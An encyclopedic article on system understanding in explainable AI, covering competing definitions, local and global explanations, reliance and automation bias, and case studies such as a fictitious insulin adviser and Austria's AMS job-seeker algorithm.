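# System understanding in explainable AI: what users know about how a system is built and behaves

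## Explanations, end users and automated advice

System understanding is what a user knows about an AI system's parts and internal behaviour across cases, not only in one. A loan applicant may learn that a short credit history led to a refusal but still not know what other factors the scoring program uses, or in which cases it tends to be wrong. The term is used in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a research field that develops ways to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Researchers in the field define the term in several competing ways.

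Much of the field's vocabulary is just as unsettled. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and noted that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates the first two, defining interpreting as making sense of something for oneself and explaining as giving someone else an account that should make it understandable. Neither an accurate account nor a visible display of a model's workings guarantees that the recipient will understand, so Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as something to find out by observation.

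### Black boxes

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. An AI system that sorts loan applications by five written rules is not a black box, because anyone can read the rules. Most current systems learn from data instead. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. General-purpose models such as those behind chatbots have billions or trillions of parameters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that these models spread information so widely across their internal units that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

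Users face a further, non-mathematical obstacle because companies disclose little about their training data, partly to protect intellectual property and partly for competitive and security reasons, as Bengio and colleagues also describe. Companies therefore have some of the information that users want but lack.

Researchers deal with opacity in two broad ways. They can build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short set of rules. Or they can keep an opaque model and explain it afterwards, for instance by changing one input at a time and observing how the output changes. Methods of the second kind are called "post-hoc". Users of a post-hoc explanation see a simplified account of the model rather than the model itself, and the simplification can mislead them.

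### What end users want to know

An end user is someone who uses a system's output for a task but did not build the system. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) includes both lay people and subject experts in the term. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is an end user, and may know nothing about neural networks but far more about bleeding in the brain than the people who trained the model.

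According to earlier research summarised in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), engineers use explainability tools mainly to debug and develop models. They also built most of the tools. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), data scientists designed explanation methods for themselves, and people without their training do not understand the results. The paper calls this "expert-centric bias".

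To find out what users might ask, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM and compiled a bank of likely user questions. It covers the system's input, output and performance, its overall logic ("how"), and the reasons for a single result ("why", "why not", "what if" and the changes that would alter or preserve the result). Because the designers were speaking on behalf of users and could be mistaken, Sipos and colleagues watched 12 art historians think aloud while they searched museum collections with an AI image-retrieval tool. The historians raised 11 kinds of question that were not in the bank. They wanted to know which museum a picture came from, how many pictures the tool could return, whether it was learning from their clicks, and, repeatedly, who had made it. Twelve people from one profession do not represent end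 users in general, but hardly any of these questions concern the mathematics of the model, and several concern the system as a whole.

One clinician in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, wanted a bleed-detection tool to warn when it might perform worse, for example because of the thickness of the scan's slices or because "your data doesn't match how I was trained". This request fits a classification cited in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), in which users care more about validation and what a system does, while developers care more about how it is built.

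### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. Either kind can take several forms, and four styles recur in research with users.

Suppose a credit-scoring program turns down a loan application. A rule-based explanation states a condition and its consequence: "The program refuses applications with more than two missed payments in the past year, and this one has three." An example-based explanation cites similar cases: "Last month an applicant with nearly the same income and debts received the same answer." A feature-based explanation describes how pieces of information, or features, affected the result: "Missed payments counted most against this application, and a steady income counted in its favour." A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result: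 "With one missed payment instead of three, the program would have approved the loan."

An explanation's style is separate from its scope. In the taxonomy of Liao and colleagues, rules and feature weights can describe a whole model as well as a single prediction, whereas counterfactuals and examples start from a particular case. Styles can also be mixed, as when a rule includes a contrast with the result the system did not give and so gives some of the information a counterfactual would.

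Each style answers some questions and leaves others open, and users do not always notice which. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave nine people three local explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants generally read the explanations correctly when the information they wanted was there. When it was missing, they often supplied a plausible answer without realising that it did not come from the explanation. Nine interviews cannot establish how common this is, but earlier studies that Xuan and colleagues review also found non-experts drawing conclusions about the whole model from a local explanation. For example, an applicant who reads that missed payments counted most in one refusal may conclude that they always count most, which a feature-based explanation of a single case does not support.

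### Mental models and reliance

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do. For example, many people believe that a room warms up faster if they turn the thermostat well past the temperature they want. They think the thermostat controls the flow of heat, as a tap controls water, but most thermostats only switch the heating on and off. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) include beliefs about an AI system's accuracy, capabilities and trustworthiness in a person's mental model of it. They warn that a wrong or incomplete model can lead people to use the system too much or too little. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes an "illusion of understanding", in which users believe they have understood an explanation although their mental model still has gaps.

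Mental models matter most when people have to decide whether to follow or reject automated advice, meaning a recommendation, prediction or answer from a machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record case by case. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both.

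To measure this, researchers often ask users for a decision, show them the advice, and then ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where only the user or only the machine was right at first.

| User's first decision | Advice | User's final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
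| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

The scheme leaves out users who make a mistake and then receive advice containing the same mistake. Under the broader definition, these users also over-rely, even though the advice did not change their answer.

People can make mostly correct decisions without relying on a system appropriately. If a system is right nine times in ten, someone who accepts all its advice will be too, without ever distinguishing good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis call this compliance, and reserve "appropriate" for reliance by people who can tell the difference and act on it.

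Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Over-reliance is a person's behaviour on a given occasion, and automation bias is one possible cause. Another is that the person had nothing to check the advice against. Romeo and Conti describe two kinds of error that follow from the bias. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice without verifying it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a nurse overlooks a falling pulse because the monitor didn't sound. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable views of AI.

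*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a system without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, where they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A reminder to check might help the first group, but the second needs a reason to side with the evidence. Knowing where a system tends to fail could give them one.

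### The insulin adviser

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with a fictitious program that advises people with type 1 diabetes on how much insulin to take before a meal. They need insulin to keep their blood glucose in balance, but the right dose varies with circumstances, and a wrong dose can cause short-term or long-term harm. The participants were volunteers who imagined themselves as patients. The researchers avoided real patients because patients' knowledge and misconceptions about diabetes vary so much.

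In the experiments, the adviser recommends either a higher dose than usual or a lower one, without specifying an amount. Each description of a situation includes three of nine possible factors. Six of the nine affect the advice, and in the first experiment they do so according to the following rules.

| Factor | Condition | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol intake | More than 1 unit | Lower dose |
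| Planned physical exercise | More than 17 minutes | Lower dose |
| Physical health | Diarrhoea and nausea | Lower dose |
| Hours slept | Fewer than 6 | Higher dose |
| Environmental temperature | Above 26 °C | Higher dose |
| Anticipated tension level | Above 3 ("a little tense") | Higher dose |

The remaining three factors, water intake so far, planned caffeine intake and mood, are fillers that have no effect on the advice. The researchers wrote the rules and the explanations by hand, so they knew exactly what a correct account of the adviser would contain and could compare it with what participants believed. In the first experiment the rules also define the correct dose, so the adviser is always right. Real systems have neither fully known rules nor advice that is always right, so findings from the adviser carry over to them only with caution.

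A patient might open the program and see a temperature of 29 °C, two planned cups of coffee, a cheerful mood and advice to take a higher dose. If the patient asks why the program advises this dose today, the local explanation is that the temperature is above 26 °C. The next day it is 20 °C, the patient has slept five hours and drunk a litre of water, and the program again advises a higher dose. The first explanation was correct, but it doesn't explain the second day's advice. A patient who had concluded from it that the advice depends essentially on temperature alone would have predicted the second day's advice incorrectly.

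A patient who asks "How does this adviser work?" is instead seeking system understanding. The answer covers all six rules, the three idle factors and the two outputs. A patient who knows these can predict the second day's advice before seeing it, and can also find reasons for doubt that no single piece of advice would reveal. For example, the exercise rule treats an 18-minute walk and a three-hour run alike, and meal size is not among the nine factors.

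A table of six rows comes close to a full global explanation of the adviser, but nobody can draw up such a table for a model with billions of parameters. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends answering a "how" question by describing the model's general logic, as rules, a decision tree or the influence of each feature. For a user who wants only an overview, it recommends giving just the top features or rules. The participants in the first insulin experiment were given less than that. They had to infer the adviser's general behaviour from 18 separate situations. Some participants received a local explanation in these situations, while the control group received none.

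## What it means to understand a system

Whether those participants came to understand the adviser depends on the definition of understanding. Researchers define it differently, and the same person can meet one definition but not another.

### Parts and predictions

Under a structural definition, users understand a system when they know its parts and how it behaves internally. For the insulin adviser, this means knowing its factors, rules and two possible recommendations.

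Van der Waa and colleagues instead define system understanding as the ability to predict, or know "how the system behaves in a novel situation and why". The situation has to be novel because a user who has seen the adviser recommend a higher dose at 29 °C could simply remember it. A user who correctly expects the same recommendation at 31 °C, after a good night's sleep and three coffees, must have some idea of what the adviser responds to. The words "and why" exclude users who predict the recommendation but are wrong about its cause.

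Both definitions leave out things that users want to know. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) drew on 222 papers to sort the knowledge that users might gain into four kinds. The first three concern the system's outputs, the processes behind them, and the user's interactions with the system, such as correcting its errors. The fourth, which they call "meta", concerns the reasons behind a system and its wider implications. The art historians who kept asking who had made their image-retrieval tool wanted this fourth kind of knowledge, which they could not have gained by learning all the tool's rules or predicting all its results.

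### Understanding as a set of abilities

We cannot directly observe whether a user understands a system, so *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding in terms of what a person can do. It distinguishes six groups of abilities and illustrates them with an AI system that ranks job applicants, including a woman named April, for a hiring manager.

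| Ability | What the person can do | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that "10" is April's rank |
| Assessing | Judge when an output, or another aspect of the system, is inadequate | April judges whether her rejection rested on a protected attribute |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with a given input | A job consultant expects the system to rank April favourably |
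| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | April adds details to her application that she knows to be influential |
| Explaining | State the causes of an output, or how the parts work together | Someone describes the branches of a decision tree and how they produce the ranking |
| Designing | Specify the parts, and their organisation, that would meet given requirements | A developer plans a system that is both accurate and fair |

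Speith and colleagues arrange these abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side just below designing. Abilities further up tend to be harder to acquire, but the order is not strict. A person who can explain how the system produced a ranking may still be unable to assess it, for example because they know nothing about the job. Not every explanation should aim for the top. A manager who only wants to follow the ranking needs only to recognise what the numbers mean, and hardly any end users need to design a system. Training a neural network does not show the ability to design in this sense, because an engineer can train a network without specifying how it functions.

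The difference between predicting and intervening matters for users of automated advice. People can learn to predict a system by watching which outputs follow which inputs, without knowing how the inputs lead to the outputs. To intervene, they have to reason backwards from the result they want to the change that would produce it, and this usually requires knowing which inputs affect the output.

Understanding may be different from ability. Krishnan argued in 2020 that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of a system's interpretability than what interpretability consists in. The same could be true of understanding, since a user might understand the insulin adviser perfectly but lack the words to explain it. In their response to Krishnan, Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept. But they want a concept that researchers can use, and they argue that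 understanding without the matching ability is of little help to a manager who has to justify a decision to an applicant.

The opposite worry is that people can seem to have an ability without understanding anything, by repeating an explanation word for word or by guessing. If the insulin adviser has only two possible recommendations, someone who guesses will be right about half the time. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting an explanation doesn't count as explaining, nor does a lucky guess count as predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to make predictions for a range of altered cases. This is a good answer, but whether a user is judged to understand the system then depends on how wide a range of cases the researcher tries.

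### Comprehension and enabledness

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension and enabledness. Comprehension is "knowing that", the kind of knowledge a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep with no sharp boundary. The framework applies to explanations of any subject, and one of the paper's examples is the English present progressive ("I am reading").

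| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension | A beginner forms the tense with a few familiar verbs but does not know when to use it | A native speaker uses it correctly but cannot say why |
| Deep comprehension | A learner knows the rules but cannot apply them in conversation | A scholar of English uses it correctly and can give the reasons |

Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme mismatches between comprehension and enabledness are rare. They define deep enabledness to include using a skill flexibly in unfamiliar circumstances, which people who have only memorised a series of steps cannot do. A person with no programming skills may run a script by pasting commands, and may even manage it again in a slightly different setting, but will get stuck when the task changes more. Comprehension, in turn, is visible to others only through what a person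 can do. The argument depends partly on how deep enabledness is defined, and anyone who counts reliable performance in familiar circumstances will find mismatches more often.

Comprehension and enabledness often develop together. Buschmeier and colleagues imagine a bank customer who applies for a loan on a website that offers counterfactual explanations. The customer knows how to read these explanations but not how banks decide on loans. After a refusal, the customer asks how a different income, loan amount or repayment period would have affected the result. The customer gains comprehension by learning from the answers that the inputs depend on one another, and that small changes to several may achieve more than a large change to one. By trying further combinations, the customer also develops enabledness, becoming better at predicting the decision and learning which loans they could get.

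### The system, the decision and the subject

Definitions also differ in what the user is supposed to understand. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) applies the distinction between global and local explanations to understanding. Its table of users' goals describes both kinds of understanding as a "feeling of satisfaction" at having achieved that understanding. People can have this feeling when they are wrong, so it cannot define understanding.

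Understanding a system can be much harder than understanding one of its results. In the hiring case, April needs to find out whether a protected attribute influenced her rejection. Speith and colleagues contrast her with Sam, an external auditor who checks whether the system treats groups of applicants fairly. Sam has to assess statistical patterns across many applicants and predict whether the system will keep to the chosen standard of fairness. He would learn little about either from an explanation of April's case, even an accurate one.

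Understanding a system also differs from understanding its subject. A nurse may know why exercise changes the need for insulin but never have seen the adviser. A user of the adviser may know that it recommends a lower dose for more than 17 minutes of exercise without knowing why exercise matters. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) sorts 315 needs for explanation into five categories, and separates questions about how software behaves from questions about the field in which people use it.

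Knowledge of the subject can easily be mistaken for knowledge of the system. In the first insulin experiment, participants who had received no explanations still identified the deciding factor in nearly 70 per cent of new situations, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that the situations were too intuitive. The participants had also already seen 18 pieces of the system's advice, so they may have learned partly from that.

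Users need to understand both the system and the subject it advises on. According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), end users who have to act on a recommendation want to know why it makes sense in their own field and situation, and explanations designed for validating a model do not tell them this. But when a system recommends a lower dose to a patient with diabetes, a convincing medical reason for the change is not evidence that the system used that reason. The patient could learn a lot about diabetes from such explanations without learning how the system works.

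### Two users of the insulin adviser

Suppose that Ines and Karl both use the insulin adviser, with the rules of the first experiment. Ines has read a description of how it works. She knows which three factors it ignores, and that it compares each of the other six with a fixed condition to recommend a higher or lower dose. The description does not give the conditions or the direction in which each factor changes the dose. One morning the temperature is 29 °C, and Ines is cheerful and plans to drink two cups of coffee. She can work out that the advice will depend only on the temperature, because the adviser ignores caffeine and mood, but she cannot tell whether it will recommend more insulin or less.

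Karl has read nothing about the adviser, but he has used it all summer. It recommends a higher dose on hotter days and ignores how much water he drinks. His water intake has risen and fallen with the temperature, so he has concluded that the adviser responds to water, and his predictions have nearly always been right. On a cool day in October, he drinks two litres of water and plans 45 minutes at the gym. He expects a higher dose, but the adviser recommends a lower one because of the exercise.

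| Definition | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Understands the adviser in outline | Does not understand it, since he mistakes an idle factor for a working one |
| Predictive (van der Waa and colleagues) | Does not understand it, though she sometimes knows which factor decides | Knows how it behaves in summer, but not why |
| Abilities (Speith and colleagues) | Can explain it in part, but cannot predict its advice | Can predict its advice within limits, but cannot explain it or intervene |
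| Comprehension and enabledness (Buschmeier and colleagues) | Has some comprehension and shallow enabledness | Has shallow comprehension, and enabledness that fails in new circumstances |
| Global and local (Hoffman and colleagues) | Has partial global understanding, and local understanding in simple cases | Has neither |

In the first insulin experiment, participants who read rule-based explanations became better than the others at naming the factor that decided the system's advice, but no better at predicting the advice. The experiment had only 45 participants, split into three groups, so a small improvement in prediction could have gone undetected.

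A defender of the structural definition could say that the conditions and directions are also parts of the adviser, so Ines never fully satisfied the definition. This is reasonable for a system of six rules, but it would mean that nobody understands a model with billions of parameters, because nobody could learn all the numbers. Speith and colleagues avoid this result by expecting an explanation only at a level of detail that matters in practice. Even listing every rule may not be enough. The adviser's rules call for a higher dose in hot weather and a lower one after more than a unit of alcohol, but they don't specify whether the dose should be higher or lower on a hot evening after three units. To know that, a user would also need to know how the rules combine.

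Karl's mistake is harder to notice because his record is so good. If he wanted to lower the recommended dose, he would drink less water, and the dose would not change. In October he has a bad reason to doubt the advice, and if he acts on it he will take too much insulin before exercising. Someone who tested him only on hot days would have concluded that he understood the adviser. For someone who has to decide when to reject advice, knowing the right reason is therefore as important as making the right prediction.

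### What understanding is for

Most people study an AI system for some further purpose. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) draw on more than 100 publications to list the goals that explanations should serve, including trust, fairness, safety and accountability. They argue that understanding is a mediator, the link through which explanations affect the other goals. In their model, an explanation method provides information, the information helps people understand the system, and their understanding affects how far they reach their goals. Circumstances influence the last two steps. If people do not reach a goal, designers can use the model to look for the step that failed.

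Langer and colleagues call understanding "crucial", and their model shows no other way for explanations to work, though they do not say outright that there is none. Most of the publications they collected asserted that explanations help with a goal without testing the claim. There is also evidence that explanations can influence users without improving their understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues measured persuasive power, an explanation's capacity to make users follow advice whether or not it is correct. In their second experiment, both rule-based and example-based explanations made people follow the adviser more often, although neither had improved predictions in the first. The comparison is indirect because different people took part in the two experiments. Still, Langer and colleagues list acceptance as a goal, and a company could apparently increase it by persuasion alone. Persuasion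 alone would not produce appropriate reliance, because it does not help users tell right advice from wrong.

Understanding also does not fix flaws in the system or the explanation. In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) argue that goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties, including faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model). A user who perfectly understands an unfaithful explanation has a false picture of the system. They also warn against trying to remove a system's biases through its explanations alone. An auditor who understands a hiring system may discover that it is unfair, but someone still has to change the system to make it fair.

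Krishnan proposed that researchers set aside vague notions such as understanding and work directly on goals like fairness. Speith and colleagues object that many goals fail because people lack the same ability, and that researchers who never describe this ability will not notice the connection. Researchers also need a separate notion of understanding to say what an explanation contributed. If a hiring system becomes fairer after its developers receive explanations, researchers cannot tell from the improvement alone whether the explanations helped the developers find the fault.

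All these accounts leave open how much understanding is enough. Speith and colleagues criticise the proposal for the European AI Act for appealing to "sufficient understanding" without considering how requirements vary with the person and the occasion. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject that supports relevant reasoning and revision. They argue that whether it is adequate depends on who wants to understand what, and why. For example, a community representative and a materials scientist may both know enough about a new technology to do their own jobs, although neither could do the other's.

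The facts do not vary in this way. Zhu and colleagues allow simplifications if they preserve the relationships that matter for the intended use. "Exercise lowers the recommended dose" adequately summarizes one of the adviser's rules for a patient who runs for an hour every day, but it is misleading for a patient who walks for 15 minutes, because the rule applies only above 17 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues group the purposes of understanding under four headings:

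- **Reflective agency** covers people's reasons for understanding when they form preferences or reconsider their goals.
- **Effective action** includes checking results and operating a system reliably.
- **Collective governance** concerns deliberation about shared priorities and acceptable trade-offs.
- **Epistemic value** is the worth of understanding to people who are curious.

This classification is based on a selective reading of the literature and its developers' own reasoning, and is illustrated with two hypothetical cases, so it does not show that designing for understanding works. Its main use is to separate reasons for understanding a system that would still apply if AI improved from those that might not. If a machine checked its own advice better than any person could, users would have less need to catch its errors. But a patient might still want to understand an insulin adviser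 to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer restrictions on daily life. Users who have to judge fallible advice today mainly need to understand a system so they can act effectively.

### Decision types and validation

For that purpose, it is useful to divide system understanding into knowing the system's decision types and validating the system. A decision type is a kind of output paired with the kind of situation in which the system gives it, such as a higher dose on hot days. Validating the system means checking whether the system as a whole works as it should for the user's own purpose. This division is a way to organize the topic, and its two parts don't correspond exactly to the definitions above. Knowing decision types is close to the predictive definition, while validation relies mostly on the ability to assess and so also on knowledge of the subject matter.

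Someone can predict a system's recommendations without judging whether they are good, and the reverse is also possible. A patient who has learned all six rules can foresee the adviser's recommendations, but may never have asked whether 17 minutes is a sensible limit for exercise. Another patient who knows none of the rules may compare several months of advice with blood glucose readings and find that the advice usually works. The two patients would also notice different faults. If an update reversed the temperature rule, the patient who knows the rules could notice at the next hot-weather recommendation, whereas the other might not notice until the readings got worse.

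Langer and colleagues' list includes two similar goals. "Education" means learning how to use a system and what its peculiarities are, and "verification" means being able to check whether the system does what it is supposed to do. They assign education to users and verification to developers, but describe some of these assignments as mostly common sense. In the classification cited in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, however, users care more than developers about validation. The two classifications may differ partly because users and developers have different things to check. Developers can test whether the insulin adviser follows its specification, but a patient has to find out whether advice that follows the specification suits their own body and habits.

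## Knowing a system's parts and inner workings

To find out whether an insulin adviser suits them, a patient has to know at least what information it uses and how. The adviser is unusually simple because it consists almost entirely of nine factors and six rules. Most systems have more parts, and some of those that matter most to users are outside the model.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, describe a more typical system. Between 2015 and 2021, a private company developed the AMS algorithm for Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice. It was meant to estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work so that counsellors could choose suitable support. It never went live, and the project stopped after privacy objections.

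### From input data to the people who act on the output

The input data are what the system receives about a particular case. For the AMS algorithm, they included a job-seeker's age, education and nationality. Users sometimes need to know what an input stands for as well as its name. One counsellor asked Schmude and colleagues about an input called "regional labour market". It showed how many jobs were available, but it was also a stand-in for the job-seeker's place of residence, which the counsellor found "quite discriminatory". Knowing the inputs also helps people challenge a decision that used incorrect or irrelevant data, or left out something relevant, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

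The training data are the past cases from which a model learned. It helps users to know whose cases these are, which years they cover and what counted as success. If employers in those years passed over older applicants, a model may give older applicants lower scores. These scores may be accurate predictions, but a counsellor who knows where they come from has a reason not to read them as judgements of the applicants' ability. The ICO also wants organisations to explain who chose the data, how they assessed its quality and what they did to make it representative.

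The model turns the inputs into a result. The AMS algorithm used logistic regression, a standard statistical method simple enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the sum *z* into a probability *p*:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one job-seeker's sum is 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of finding work. If a long gap in employment lowers the sum by 0.6, the chance falls to 45 per cent. For another job-seeker, whose sum is 3, the same gap lowers the chance only from 95 to 92 per cent. The weight is the same for both, but its effect on the result depends on the person's other features. A counsellor doesn't need the formula, but would benefit from knowing which features raise the score, which lower it, and that the size of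 the effect varies.

Systems also apply thresholds and other processing to a model's output. The AMS algorithm produced a short-term and a long-term score and assigned job-seekers to groups. If the threshold between two groups were 50 per cent, the employment gap would move the first job-seeker into the lower group and leave the second where they were. People usually choose these thresholds, often with budgets or staffing in mind, and can move them without changing the model. Sometimes the raw output also needs explaining. The ICO points out that in fraud detection it may be a "distance" between one customer's transactions and other people's, which means little to the customer by itself.

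The interface determines how much of this the user sees. A counsellor whose screen shows only a group label cannot tell a job-seeker at 49 per cent from one at 10 per cent. That counsellor would benefit from knowing that the label is based on a score, and whether the screen shows when information is missing or out of date.

The people who act on the output are the last part of the system. AMS counsellors could overrule the group assignment, but they had to give a reason. Agreeing would therefore have taken less effort than disagreeing, as it did in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues report. A job-seeker who knows this rule can better judge how much weight to give a counsellor's agreement. The ICO adds that people should know who is accountable for the system, whom to ask for a human review, and how long the review will take. The people in charge may not know the system well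 themselves. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites the legal scholars Calo and Citron, who observed that agency officials do not seem to understand the automated systems they commissioned.

### The parts of an AI assistant

An AI assistant in 2026 answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, but the company that offers it adds other parts, most of which the company can change without retraining anything.

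| Part | What it does | What a user can usefully know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the replies and the requests to other parts | Its name and version, and roughly when its training data end |
| Standing instructions | Set the tone, the task and any forbidden subjects before the conversation starts | Who wrote them, and what they favour or exclude |
| Retrieval | Finds passages on the web or in a document collection and adds them to the model's input | Which sources it searches, and how current they are |
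| Tools | Carry out tasks such as calculating, running code or sending email | Which tools are available, which ones a reply relied on, and which actions need the user's approval |
| Memory | Carries information from earlier conversations into later ones | What it contains, and how to correct or delete it |
| Filters | Block or change some requests and replies | That a refusal may come from a filter and not from a lack of information |

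Two assistants built on the same model can therefore give different answers. Suppose someone asks whether they can eat grapefruit while taking a certain medicine, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The model may have learned something false, retrieval may have found an outdated leaflet, the memory may contain a medicine the user no longer takes, or the assistant may have left out the warning because it was instructed to keep replies short. A user who knows about these parts can check the cited leaflet and the memory instead of just asking again.

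This knowledge also goes out of date. A company can rewrite the standing instructions overnight, and the assistant will then behave differently under the same name.

### How a device is built and what it is for

Philosophers of technology describe devices as having a dual nature: a structure, which people can observe and measure, and a purpose, which people have to interpret. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues call these "Architecture" and "Relevance" in *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*. For example, a job-seeker could know every part of the AMS algorithm without knowing why the employment service wanted it.

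The purpose matters because the same structure can serve different ends. An employment service could use low scores from the same formula to find the people who most need its expensive training courses, or the people it would rather not spend the money on. But knowing the purpose isn't enough either. Someone who knew only that the AMS algorithm helped counsellors choose suitable support would not know that a job-seeker's place of residence affected the score.

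Schmude and colleagues use a finer distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between three ways to explain behavior such as an alarm clock's buzzing. From the mechanical stance, the clock buzzes because a circuit has closed. From the design stance, it buzzes because its makers designed it to wake its owner at the set time. From the intentional stance, it buzzes because its owner wants enough time before leaving for work.

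Schaffer and colleagues studied how people explain structure and purpose in nine conversations in which one student taught another the board game Quarto. The explainers generally began with the pieces and rules, and often did not foresee what listeners would want to know about purpose until the listeners asked. One listener, for example, wondered why they should hand over a piece that would let the other player win. When the explainers later watched recordings of the conversations, their comments mentioned listeners' questions about structure 85 times and questions about purpose 21 times. According to the explainers, though, the questions about purpose tended to concern what listeners needed to fully understand the game and play it. The researchers interviewed only the explainers, and Quarto is much simpler than an AI system. The study gives a reason to explain both structure and purpose,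 but it did not test whether doing so improves understanding.

### What people ask when they may ask anything

Surveys suggest that people want to know how AI systems work. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a German-language study, most respondents thought it important for AI-based recommendation systems to explain how their algorithms work and how they process data. But people readily agree that an explanation would be important when they are prompted by a questionnaire. Schmude and colleagues instead let people choose their own questions.

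They recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Twelve considered the AMS algorithm, and the other twelve considered a health wristband for older people, which tracks movement, raises an alarm after a fall, and records sleeping and eating habits. Some participants, such as personnel counsellors, care workers and a doctor, would have used the system at work. Others, such as job-seekers and retired people, would have been subject to it. Each participant imagined taking part in a small referendum on whether to introduce the system, and had 30 minutes to question a researcher before voting. Participants had no guidance for the first 15 minutes, then received a shortened version of Liao and colleagues' question bank for the remaining 15.

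| Subject | Number of questions | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features it considers, what it can do, what mistakes it makes |
| System usage | 89 | How to operate it, who uses it, how it fits into an organisation |
| System context | 69 | Why anyone wants to introduce it, who is responsible, what will follow |
| Data | 43 | Where the training data come from, whether personal data are safe |

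These totals overstate people's spontaneous interest in technical matters. Participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after they had received the question bank. One job-seeker read out the question about what data the system was trained on and said, "I don't understand the 'trained' part." However, participants asked most of the questions about the AMS algorithm's input features without prompting. They also asked about errors and limitations in the first phase, but nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they saw the question on the list.

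People asked very different questions about the two systems. Of the 31 questions about practical operation, 30 concerned the wristband, such as whether people could shower with it. Of the 14 about relations between people, 13 concerned the AMS algorithm. One counsellor pointed out that some job-seekers open up only after several conversations, and asked whether such a dialogue would still be possible.

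Schmude and colleagues connect this difference to perceived risk. Participants who saw high risks asked more about the intentions behind a system, whereas those who saw low risks asked more about how it operates. This makes sense, because a list of features will not reassure someone who suspects that an employment agency wants to save money at their expense. But the evidence comes mainly from comparing the two systems, which differ in much more than risk. Nearly everyone thought the wristband had low risks and high benefits, and 11 of 12 voted for it, while the AMS algorithm received five votes for, six against and one abstention. People might ask about showering simply because they would wear the device. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present the same system to different people as more or less risky.

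Participants could choose their own questions, but they did not always feel that they understood the system better afterwards. After the answers, nine were more confident in their decision, but only four rated their understanding higher than before, and six rated it lower. One of the six said the conversation had made them realise that they did not understand the system. A lower rating can be a sign of progress if the person has discovered a real gap in their understanding. Other participants sensed that something was missing but could not say what. Some tried to rely on someone else's judgement, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?"

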